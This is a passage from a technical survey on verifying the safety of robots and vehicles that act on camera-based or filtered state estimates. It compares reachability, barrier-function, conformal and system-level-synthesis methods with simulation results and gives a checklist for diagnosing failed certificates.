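|ν_i| ≤ κ·√S_ii, with S = CΣCᵀ + R

S is the covariance that the filter itself expects the innovation to have. It combines the uncertainty of the estimate, converted into measurement units by the matrix C, with the sensor noise R. The number κ sets how many standard deviations the adversary may use. The Hamiltonian becomes

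H = max over u, min over d and ν, of ∇V · F(z, u, d, ν)

where F is the rate at which the belief changes.

The failure set has to grow as well, because an estimated position just outside an obstacle is no reassurance if it could be wrong by a metre. The margin becomes

ℓ(z) = l(x̂) − κ·√λ

where λ is the variance of the position error in the direction where it is largest. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and κ = 3, every obstacle grows by 0.6 metres all round.

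Existing solvers can handle this game, although the examples rely on learned value functions because they have six to nine dimensions. The same formulation could also verify a finished controller that acts on the belief, if the controller's command replaces the maximum over u.

### A guarantee for each instant

The method comes with a theorem. If V(z,t) is positive, the true state is outside the failure set at time t with a probability that depends only on κ and the number of estimated position coordinates. For two coordinates, the probability is at least

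1 − exp(−κ²/2)

which is 98.9% for κ = 3 and 86.5% for κ = 2.

The proof starts from the fact that V never exceeds ℓ. A positive V therefore means the estimated position is more than κ·√λ from the failure set. If the error is normally distributed with covariance Σ, then with the stated probability the error lies in an ellipse whose longest half-axis is κ·√λ. In that case, the true position is within κ·√λ of the estimate and so outside the failure set.

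The adversarial innovation is meant to make the controller keep V positive from one instant to the next, so that the theorem continues to apply. This proof does not use the innovation.

Like coverage per image, the 98.9% applies to each instant separately, not to a whole run. Paudel and Borquez leave proving a bound for whole runs to future work.

The theorem also requires Σ to be the true covariance of the error or a known upper bound on it, and an extended Kalman filter only approximates the true covariance. The limit on the innovation is another weakness, because real innovations have no upper limit and a single one outside the box could carry the belief into the unsafe set. Paudel and Borquez nonetheless call the limit conservative, because the adversary may pick the worst permitted innovation at every instant.

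### Collision rates in three simulations

Paudel and Borquez used the value function in a safety filter that intervenes when V gets close to zero. They tested it on three problems:

- **Pursuit:** a vehicle must stay 0.25 metres away from a pursuer whose relative position it estimates with an extended Kalman filter.
- **Quadrotor:** a drone flies past an obstacle in worst-case wind. It estimates its position with a filter designed for bounded noise instead of random noise.
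- **Car:** a car measures its position from a beacon that becomes less accurate with distance, and never measures its heading.

The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The pursuit column has three figures, for initial variances of 0.001, 0.025 and 0.05. The quadrotor column has separate figures for κ = 2 and κ = 3 where κ matters. The constant margins enlarge the ordinary unsafe set by a fixed amount, based on either the variance at which the filter settles or the largest variance considered. The belief barrier function is an earlier method that limits how fast a margin computed from the belief may shrink.

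| Safety filter | Pursuit | Quadrotor | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 / 28.0 / 25.4 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 30.4 / 26.9 / 24.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Constant margin, settled variance | 10.7 / 8.5 / 7.1 | 4.20 / 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Constant margin, largest variance | 7.2 / 5.0 / 4.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Belief barrier function | 7.7 / 5.2 / 3.8 | 16.7 / 2.5 | 1.20 |
| Estimation-aware | 2.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.55 / 0 | 0 |

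In the pursuit problem, the estimation-aware filter was clearly the safest. It first intervened after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds on average, while the filter that treats the estimate as exact did so only after 1.4 to 1.8 seconds, when the pursuer was already too close.

The estimation-aware filter had less of an advantage over a constant margin in the other two problems. With the smaller margin, based on the settled variance, the car collided in 3 of 2,000 runs. It never collided with the filter, but that difference could be chance. The larger margin also prevented every collision. The filter changed the car's steering 36% less than the larger margin did, though about 23% more than the smaller one.

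The 2.5% collision rate in the pursuit problem, measured at the lowest initial variance, is higher than the theorem's 1.1% bound. The two are consistent because the bound applies to any one instant, while each run lasted 5 seconds. The value function also covers only one second, and it was least accurate at this variance. On a slice of the problem that could be solved on a grid, the learned function labelled 8.5% of the unsafe set as safe, compared with 4% to 5% at higher variances.

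Safety required much larger unsafe sets. In the pursuit problem, their area averaged 13.6 times that of the exact-state sets at the lowest variance and 37 times at the highest. For the quadrotor, the area was 3.65 times as large on average when the filter first intervened with κ = 3. Paudel and Borquez give no such figure for the car.

The noise is deliberately large, to make the estimator's effect visible. In the pursuit problem, the standard deviation of the position error settles at 0.22 metres, almost the collision distance. The adversary can then shift the estimate at up to 0.95 metres per second along each axis, which is faster than the vehicles move (0.75 metres per second). As a result, the filter intervened in 91% to 100% of the pursuits.

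### GUARDIAN: bounding the state at run time

A filter's covariance does not account for an attacker who tampers with the images. GUARDIAN, which Rober and colleagues presented in February 2026, instead computes the uncertainty from each image as it arrives:

1. A network verifier bounds the estimator's output over every image whose pixels all lie within ε, the attacker's limit, of the received ones.
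2. GUARDIAN widens these bounds by the estimator's largest error on untampered images. The resulting box X̄ contains the true state.
3. For the command u that the ordinary controller proposes, GUARDIAN computes the worst value that the next state could have:

 Φ(X̄, u) = min over s in X̄ and d of V(f(s, u, d))

 where f gives the next state instead of a rate of change.
4. If Φ is zero or more, the command goes through. Otherwise, GUARDIAN replaces it with the command that makes Φ largest.

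V comes from the standard game, which is normally unsound for a machine that acts on estimates, so the safety proof needs two assumptions. First, V is smooth near the edge of the safe set, and for any convex group of states there, there is one direction in which pushing the control never lowers V for any state in the group. Second, the box is small enough that, whenever GUARDIAN intervenes, all the states in the box that some command could endanger within one step fit inside one such group.

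Engineers can check the first assumption in advance, but the second depends on the image, so the machine has to check it while running. The proof also covers only systems with a single control input.

These assumptions exclude cases such as the cart on the rail when its limits are 0.25 metres either side of the middle and the position error can reach 0.3 metres. The box can then include both ends of the rail. The controller must command the cart left at the right end and right at the left end, so no common direction works for every position in the box.

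On the runway, the two edges are far enough apart for the method to work. Rober and colleagues attacked the taxiing network by changing each pixel by up to 0.021 to push the estimate toward a target. From the same starting state, the aircraft left the runway without GUARDIAN but stayed on it with GUARDIAN. For about 3 metres of the run, the box included states outside the safe set, but the hardest possible right turn moved every candidate state in a safe direction. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the boxes, and none left the runway. These trajectories all come from one attacked run, so they support the proof but are little evidence about other attacks.

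Another test used an estimator with a short memory, a network that reads the last three sets of distances to four landmarks. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, small changes in the distances caused larger position errors in some places. GUARDIAN's boxes grew in those places, so it kept the vehicle further from the boundary without any retuning. An ordinary safety filter let some vehicles cross the boundary.

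Rober and colleagues object that Lin and colleagues' method relies on an abstraction of the closed loop, which is hard to obtain for complicated control pipelines. The objection is fair for a planner with its own memory, or for several modules that hand over to one another, because h must include every part of them. GUARDIAN needs nothing from the pipeline except its output command, but it does require known dynamics and a value function. Its bound on the estimator's ordinary error is also an error set that someone has to justify.

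### Barrier functions with an uncertain state

A control barrier function does without a value function, and so without a grid. An engineer writes down a margin b(x) that is positive inside the safe set, and requires

ḃ ≥ −α·b

for some positive number α. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. At each step, a filter picks the command closest to the controller's that satisfies this condition. This usually takes less than a millisecond, but it can be hard to find a function b for which a suitable command always exists.

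Estimation error makes that harder still. For the cart, the margin at the right end is 0.25 − x. The wind can push outward at 0.4 metres per second, and the cart may be up to ē further right than its estimate. The condition therefore becomes

u ≤ α(0.25 − x̂ − ē) − 0.4

At the left end, the same reasoning gives

u ≥ −α(0.25 + x̂ − ē) + 0.4

Some command satisfies both only if

ē + 0.4/α ≤ 0.25

This is the limit found earlier for the proportional controller, with α in place of the gain. If the error can reach 0.3 metres, no value of α works.

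Measurement-robust barrier functions, which Dean and colleagues introduced in 2020, tighten the condition by an amount that depends on the error at the current state. They protect the original safe set, but there may be no such function when the error is large, as in the cart example. A robust barrier function can always be built from an ordinary one, but its two tuning constants do not adjust to the size of the error. An adaptive version adjusts them, but once the error passes a certain level, it guarantees only that the system stays inside an enlarged safe set.

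Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with all three on a one-variable system whose sensor was much more sensitive to noise near one boundary. The robust version was equally cautious at both boundaries, and the adaptive version crossed the one where the sensor was more sensitive. The measurement-robust version was more cautious than GUARDIAN and could no longer find a valid command when the noise limit doubled.

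In a follow-up paper from August 2026, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How tested such filters on vehicles heading straight for an obstacle. When estimation error leaves it unclear which side of the obstacle's centre the vehicle is on, no single direction is safe for all its possible positions, and GUARDIAN's assumptions fail. With GUARDIAN, the vehicle often got stuck in front of the obstacle, and in some runs it collided.

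Their alternative splits the barrier condition in two. The filter assumes the worst state in the box for the part of ḃ that doesn't depend on the command. It uses the estimate alone to decide which way the command should push, so it commits to one side. This is unsafe if the command has a very different effect at the true state, but a quick calculation after each step can often certify the chosen command. A second version replaces the worst-case search with a neural network, which is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee.

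The table shows results from 1,000 runs per filter for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and position errors of up to 0.3 metres.

| Safety filter | Unsafe runs (%) | Runs that timed out (%) | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Robust, both constants 1.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive robust | 15.7 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Safe for every state in the box | 0 | 2.0 | 45.28 |
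| Split condition | 0 | 0 | 2.27 |
| Split condition, learned | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

GUARDIAN is missing because its grid cannot handle 12 variables.

The learned version also ran on a robot dog that had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of how far it had moved. That estimate fell short by up to 18%, and the experimenters also shifted it sideways by 15 centimetres. The robot hit an obstacle in 3 of 10 trials with an ordinary barrier function and in none of 10 with the learned filter. Ten trials each is a small number, but the recorded paths show how the collisions happened. In one, the robot was much further along its path than it estimated and walked into the second obstacle.

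### A probability for the whole run

These barrier filters take the error bound as given. In August 2026, Jahanshahi and Chen combined a calibrated bound with a control barrier-value function, which is a reachability value function that also satisfies a barrier condition. The engineer therefore doesn't have to invent b. The method has four steps:

1. Record runs with the safety filter switched on, and calibrate one error radius by conformal prediction, with the largest error at the sampling times as each run's score.
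2. Enlarge the radius between sampling times, using a limit on how fast the error can grow.
3. Replace the safety margin at x̂ with the smallest margin at any state within that radius.
4. Treat the measurement corrections as a bounded disturbance on the estimate, and solve the game over x̂.

The true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α, where α is again the acceptable failure probability. Paudel and Borquez's theorem lacks this kind of guarantee. The game also has no more dimensions than the original system, because it doesn't use the covariance. The drawback is that the radius doesn't shrink when the estimator becomes more certain during a run.

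Calibration is circular because the filter depends on the radius and the calibration runs depend on the filter. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. In their example, the repetition makes no difference because the control input affects the true state and the estimate equally and so cancels out of the error.

That example is a simulated vehicle passing between two obstacles. The method obtained a radius of 0.074 from 500 calibration runs with α = 0.05. Jahanshahi and Chen report that the observed safety rate exceeded 95%, but do not give the exact figure.

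The guarantee covers only disturbances like the randomly varying ones in the calibration runs. The vehicle's estimator never corrects its velocity estimate, so a steady push of 0.1, which the stated disturbance limit allows, would cause a velocity error of 0.5 by the end of the 5-second horizon. That is almost seven times the calibrated radius, which is supposed to cover position and velocity errors together. A vehicle that may meet a steady wind would need calibration runs with steady winds.

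### VISION-SLS: designing the controller with its memory

The methods above take the estimator as given and override its controller when necessary. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, which they presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July, design the controller and its use of past measurements together. A pretrained vision network and a small added network first reduce each image to a few numbers y, which should be close to a linear function Cx of the state. A fitted polynomial bounds the remaining error at each state. The command at step k is then

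u_k = v_k + the sum over earlier measurements j of K_{k,j}·(y_j − C·z_j)

where v and z are the planned commands and states, and the gains K determine how strongly each past measurement affects the command. (A further term corrects for the starting state.) The controller thus has a memory but needs no separate state estimate.

Choosing the gains directly is hard because each one affects everything that follows. System level synthesis (the "SLS" in the name) optimises how much each disturbance and measurement error moves the state later, then recovers the gains from the result. The worst-case deviation from the plan is the sum of the sizes of these effects, each multiplied by the limit on the disturbance or error that causes it.

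In the one-variable system, a disturbance that acted σ seconds ago contributes (1 + 3σ)·exp(−2σ) times its size to the present x, and a measurement error from the same time contributes −9σ·exp(−2σ) times its size. Adding up the magnitudes of these factors over half a second and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.111, the same value as the joint map. The gains in that example were fixed, but VISION-SLS can change them to make the sum smaller.

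VISION-SLS also chooses the path, so it can avoid places where the camera sees poorly. In a simulated car park with part of the overhead view obscured, it drove around the obscured area, whereas a planner that assumed perfect observations drove through it. Over 750 runs, VISION-SLS broke a constraint in 1.6%, compared with 6.5% for that planner and 56% for a planner that sought better views but left no safety margin.

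The guarantee covers every run in which the error bounds hold, and either of two gaps could account for the 1.6% failure rate. The perception bound covered only 99% of 500 test states. According to the appendix to the preprint of *VISION-SLS* (2026), the implementation also leaves out the error from linearising the dynamics, which the proof requires it to include.

VISION-SLS plans around one path instead of mapping all unsafe states, so it can handle much larger systems than a grid-based method can. Leeman and colleagues applied it to a simulated humanoid robot with 59 state variables doing a backflip, using joint and body-position measurements instead of a camera. No run violated a constraint, but computing the controller took about 3.2 hours, compared with 3.6 seconds for the car.

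They also tested it on a small wheeled robot that drove past office furniture using its onboard camera. They trained the vision component on 1,096 images, and a constant error bound covered 99.8% of the errors along the route. The robot avoided the furniture and stayed within the computed limits in all three runs.

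## Checking a certificate and reading a failed one

Verification of a perception-driven controller can fail a safe machine (a false alarm) when the adversary wins with errors that no real sensor would produce. It can also certify a machine that can fail (a false assurance) when real conditions fall outside the model, for example because an error, a gust or a delay is larger than the model allows.

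### Where false alarms come from

Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a run a spurious counterexample if it breaks the requirement in the model but the real system cannot follow it. Their tutorial covers models that divide the state space into cells. In these models, a computed set that is slightly too large can touch a cell that the true set misses, and a few such steps can add up to a run that is impossible for the real system.

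Even with an exact solver, an error set can allow runs the real system cannot produce, because the adversary can jump between extreme errors, choose the error components independently, or apply an error at a state where the camera never causes one.

A camera surrogate can also cause false alarms if its hidden variables have no physical meaning. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that engineers set wide bounds on these variables, so the verifier has to consider far more images than the system ever produces.

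### Tracing a failure back to an image

An engineer can investigate a failed verification in five steps.

1. **Extract the worst-case errors.** Start from the unsafe state. At each time step, find the d and e that minimise ∇V · h(x, d, e), and use them to compute the next state. Lin and colleagues plot the true path beside the perceived one, x + e, which shows what the controller was reacting to.
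2. **Replay them.** Simulate the closed-loop map with these errors and a fine time step. If the run misses the failure set, the solver's approximations are the first suspect, though slightly different errors might still succeed.
3. **Render the scene.** Produce images at the states along the true path, in every kind of light and weather the machine will meet. Run the estimator on them and compare its errors with the ones the adversary used.
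4. **Search for a worse image.** If none of these errors is large enough, vary the scene to look for one that is.
5. **Decide.** If a plausible scene causes the failure, change the controller, the estimator or the permitted conditions. Otherwise, look for evidence that would justify a smaller error set.

If the solver used limits on the commands, it returns a worst-case command, and in the first step the engineer must also find a permitted error that makes the controller issue that command. If no such error exists, the limits were too loose.

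A set-propagation tool returns a counterexample as a sequence of sets instead of a single run. To test it, Peper and colleagues take the first set, compute where its states can go in one step, keep only the part that lies in the next set, and repeat. If nothing is left at some step, the counterexample is spurious. One can then split the cell where the run broke off and verify again. If the test itself uses sets that are too large, an empty result still shows that the counterexample is spurious, but a non-empty result doesn't show that it is real.

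In the fourth step, the image only has to cause an error as harmful as the adversary's, not exactly the same error. The taxiing aircraft's errors affect its steering only through the sum a·e_x + b·e_θ, so the search can maximise this sum in the harmful direction. The search should vary physical conditions such as the height of the sun, not individual pixels, because a search over pixels may find an image that causes the error but that only an attacker could produce.

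The scene also has to stay consistent over the whole run. If the required errors need a low sun at one moment and a high sun a second later, no real drive would produce them. The last test is therefore a closed-loop simulation in one consistent scene. The falsifier that Akinwande and colleagues use already works this way because it starts with scenes instead of errors.

Justifying a smaller error set requires either data from the states in question or a network verifier's bound on the error over every scene a surrogate can produce. A search that finds no harmful image is not enough by itself, because one may still exist.

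Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, automated much of this decision for an aircraft that lands by camera and for a racing drone. Their algorithm learns a perception contract from sampled images, using one regression for the centre of the set of possible estimates at each state and another for its radius. If the contract is too loose to prove safety, the algorithm narrows the range of environments and learns a new one. As the range shrinks to a single environment, the contract should approach the network's actual output there. When it does, the process ends with either a provably safe range of environments or a real violation. One of the dangerous conditions the algorithm found was a sun low on the horizon.

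Their formula requires about 15,000 samples to estimate a contract's coverage to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. It assumes the contract was chosen before the samples were drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. A fresh set of images would give a more reliable estimate.

### What a more realistic adversary costs

To stop the error from jumping, an engineer can limit its rate of change to some number ρ. The error then becomes part of the state:

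ẋ = h(x, d, e)

ė = w, with |w| ≤ ρ

The adversary now chooses w instead of the error e, which must still stay inside its box. Each component of the error adds a dimension to the grid. The taxiing aircraft goes from three variables to five, which raises the estimated solving time from 2 seconds to about 6 hours. Leaving out the distance along the runway, which has no effect in that model, reduces the estimate to a few minutes. The rover has four variables and three error components, so its grid would need 10¹⁴ points.

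The extracted errors show whether the extra dimensions are worth adding. If the adversary holds one extreme throughout, as it does against the cart with proportional steering, a rate limit can only delay the failure. A rate limit helps more for an aircraft with a high cross-track gain, where the adversary benefits from reversing the errors at the end of each swing. A quick test is to smooth the extracted errors to a realistic rate and replay them. If the run still fails, the jumps in the errors did not cause the alarm. A safe run is inconclusive, because other slowly changing errors may still cause a failure.

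Independent components are cheaper to deal with. In the earlier hand calculation, errors of 2 metres and 0.1 radians shifted the steering angle by 0.026 and 0.044 radians and held the aircraft 5.4 metres from the centreline. If the two errors are in fact independent and normally distributed, the same coverage needs only

√(0.026² + 0.044²) ≈ 0.051 radians

which corresponds to 3.9 metres. The engineer can measure a·e_x + b·e_θ on every test image and bound it directly, without assuming any distribution. This adds no dimensions, but the bound has to be recomputed whenever the gains change.

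Errors that are impossible at a given state need no extra dimensions either, because the error set can depend on the state.

### Checks on a passed verification

The most important check is whether the estimation error stays inside the error set on fresh closed-loop runs with the final controller, in the conditions of use. If it stays inside from start to finish in all of 300 runs, then with 95% confidence it would leave the set in fewer than 1% of such runs.

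Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) developed a formal version of this check for probabilistic models in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They use recorded runs to build a model with an interval for each transition probability, then compute the lowest probability of a safe run that the intervals allow. They then use runs from a new environment to estimate the chance that its true transition probabilities lie in those intervals. The method therefore reports how likely a run is to be safe if the model applies separately from how likely the model is to apply. In tests that included the hill-climbing car, it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

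The next check is to halve the grid spacing and solve again. If the numerical error is proportional to the spacing, the remaining error is about as large as the change. For example, if the margin falls from 1.2 to 1.0 metres, the true margin is probably near 0.8. For the aircraft, solving on the finer grid takes about half a minute. The solver can only extrapolate outside the grid, so another useful check is whether any run leaves it.

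Limits on a neural network's commands that are computed on a grid may hold only at the grid points. Lin and colleagues computed the rover's limits on a grid with points up to 0.2 metres and 0.063 radians apart. To cover every state between the points, the error box at each point must grow by half a cell in every direction. One second after the lights go off, this raises the heading allowance from 0.02 to about 0.05 radians. After five seconds the increase matters much less, because the allowance is already 0.1 radians.

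Random samples are a poor substitute for bounds that hold over whole cells. In an example from Peper and colleagues, 10,000 samples are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a model of a small vehicle includes every transition whose probability is at least 10%. But the model has 1,000 equal cells, so no transition can have a probability above 0.1%, and the guarantee covers none of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would take about 85 million samples.

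Timing needs a check on the real hardware, based on the longest delay in the logs rather than the average. When the controller issues a command, the estimate behind it is as old as the processing time, and the command then stays in force until the next one. When Chakraborty and colleagues added a safety monitor to the taxiing aircraft, its control rate fell from 33 to 25 updates a second. At the lower rate, if the computer handles one image at a time, the estimate in use can be up to 0.08 seconds old. In that time, an aircraft that points 0.25 radians outward and turns at 0.3 radians per second moves 0.1 metres sideways and turns by 0.024 radians. The earlier formula for the resting distance shows that these errors use up 0.9 of the 10 metres. With a total delay of 0.2 seconds, they would use up 2.3 metres.

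The engineer can also use logs to check whether the disturbance set is large enough, by subtracting the motion that f predicts without disturbance from the machine's actual motion and comparing the difference with the assumed limit. The true positions must come from a more accurate sensor than the one under test. Short intervals exaggerate measurement noise. If each position is accurate to 1 centimetre, two readings 0.1 seconds apart can produce a false drift of 0.2 metres per second. Readings one second apart reduce this error to 0.02 metres per second but hide shorter gusts, so it makes sense to try several intervals.

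### Controllers that switch

A controller that switches abruptly between commands is especially sensitive to timing. Take a cart without wind that always drives toward the middle at 1 metre per second:

ẋ = −sign(x̂) = −sign(x + e)

If the estimation error can reach 0.2 metres, the adversary can drive the cart outward while it is less than 0.2 metres from the middle, so the continuous-time map gives a bound of 0.2 metres. This is within the limit of 0.25. But if the real controller holds each command for 0.1 seconds, the cart can start moving outward at just under 0.2 metres and reach 0.3, so the certificate does not hold for the real controller. With proportional steering and a gain of 2, the same hold time would not change the bound.

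Very small errors can also cause a failure. Suppose a vehicle drives forward at 1 metre per second toward an obstacle 2 metres ahead that extends half a metre to each side. It also moves sideways at 1 metre per second, to the right if its estimate puts it right of the obstacle's centre and to the left otherwise. With perfect sensing, it is clear of the obstacle after half a second. With errors of up to 2 centimetres and very fast updates, the adversary can keep reversing the sideways motion until the vehicle hits the obstacle very near its centre.

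A better formula for the command cannot remove this weakness if the command depends only on the measured state. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that arbitrarily small errors can keep such a controller from reaching its target when it must also avoid an obstacle. Their solution is a hybrid controller, which combines continuous feedback with discrete modes, such as "pass on the left".

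A minimum hold time also works here, as it did for the system on a circle. Any hold time over 0.04 seconds is enough, because the distance the vehicle moves between updates is then more than twice the largest error.

Sontag gives a general version of this result. If a system can be steered to its target at all, some switching controller will bring it close, as long as updates are frequent enough and the errors are small compared with the shortest time between updates. *Feedback stabilization and Lyapunov functions* also relates the tolerable error to the sampling rate.

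Sontag and Ledyaev proved that a controller that tolerates small errors under arbitrarily fast updates exists if and only if the system has a continuously differentiable control-Lyapunov function. Such a function measures distance from the target, and some command can always reduce it. A wheeled robot that has to park at a given position and heading has no such function. To tolerate such errors, its controller therefore needs either a memory or a minimum time to hold each command.

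A verifier should model a switching controller with its actual update schedule, including the shortest and longest intervals between updates. Wherever a permitted error can move the estimate across a switching boundary, the solver must evaluate the commands on both sides. If the controller remembers its mode, each mode needs its own value function, so two modes double the computation.

### Running the real network in a simulator

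Chakraborty and Bansal's unsafe tube for the taxiing aircraft offers an independent check because they computed it from the real network's commands at about a million grid points in the X-Plane flight simulator, not from an error set. They also computed the tube for perfect estimates. If a state is unsafe only with the real network, the network's vision errors are the cause.

Lin and colleagues used the same grid for both tubes, so an engineer could compare them point by point. If a state is unsafe with the real network but certified under the error box, the certificate may give false assurance. If the state is unsafe only under the error box, the result may be a false alarm, although the failure could still occur in different light.

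Besides the poor view near the runway's edges and the lopsided view from the wing, the main visual cause of failure was the side marking, which the network mistook for the centreline. To confirm this, Chakraborty and Bansal changed only the brightness of the marking in a night image, and the position error fell as the marking got darker. But from one position near the left edge, the aircraft taxied safely in the morning and left the runway at night, when the centreline was not clearly visible.

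Another test case was a wheeled robot that navigates offices by camera. It clipped the corner of a table, tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow, and ran into a glass door because it could see the floor on the other side. It also drove into one of the walls, but the network steered correctly when that wall was recoloured to match another. The analysis covered 24 million states and took 6.5 days, compared with an estimated 11,000 days to simulate a run from every state.

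In the 2024 extension, Chakraborty and colleagues added the time of day and cloud cover as variables and learned a value function for each of five runways. Clouds made little difference, because the network averages neighbouring pixels before it processes the image. They also tried to predict failures from the size of the network's error alone, but some states with large errors were safe and some with small errors led the aircraft off the runway. Changing the error threshold did not fix this.

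They then trained a monitor to recognise images from unsafe states and slowed the aircraft whenever it raised an alarm. This cut the unsafe share of the state space from 25.75% to 14.83%. On a San Francisco runway that was not in the training data, the monitor caught 99.9% of the unsafe images, but it also flagged many safe ones, so its overall accuracy was only about 71%. Retraining the vision network on the failures shrank the unsafe tube by 20% but made some states on another runway worse.

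None of this proves that the controller is safe. The tube covers only the rendered conditions, and its accuracy depends on how well the simulator reproduces them. The images on the taxiing grid are 1.5 metres apart along the runway, and the network may behave differently between them. The 2024 value functions are learned approximations, and their training images end 250 metres down the runway. A run covers up to 50 metres in its 10-second horizon at 5 metres per second, so one that starts beyond about 200 metres can end where there are no images. The failures are easier to trust because anyone can replay them in the simulator.

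### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The worst-case error jumps between extremes | No limit on its rate of change | Smooth the errors and replay them; if the run is then safe, solve again with the error as part of the state |
| The worst-case error stays at a corner of the box | Components chosen independently | Bound the combination of errors that the controller actually uses |
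| No image along the run produces the required error | Error set too large at those states | Search over scenes, then collect data there and set a local bound |
| The replayed run misses the failure set | Numerical error or loose limits on the commands | Refine the grid and look for an error that produces the worst-case command |
| Fresh runs leave the error set | Calibration under another controller or other conditions | Recalibrate with the final controller in the conditions of use |
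| The margin shrinks on a finer grid | Discretisation error | Keep refining until the change is small compared with the margin |
| A run from between two certified grid points fails | Command limits that hold only at grid points | Widen the error box by half a cell and solve again |
| The machine overshoots or flips between commands | Hold time missing from the model, or a switching controller | Simulate the real update schedule with small alternating errors |
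| Logged motion differs from the prediction by more than the disturbance limit | Disturbance set too small, or wrong dynamics | Compare the two over several time intervals |
| A certified state is unsafe with the real network in a simulator | Error set too small, or numerical error | Replay the run and measure the estimation error along it |
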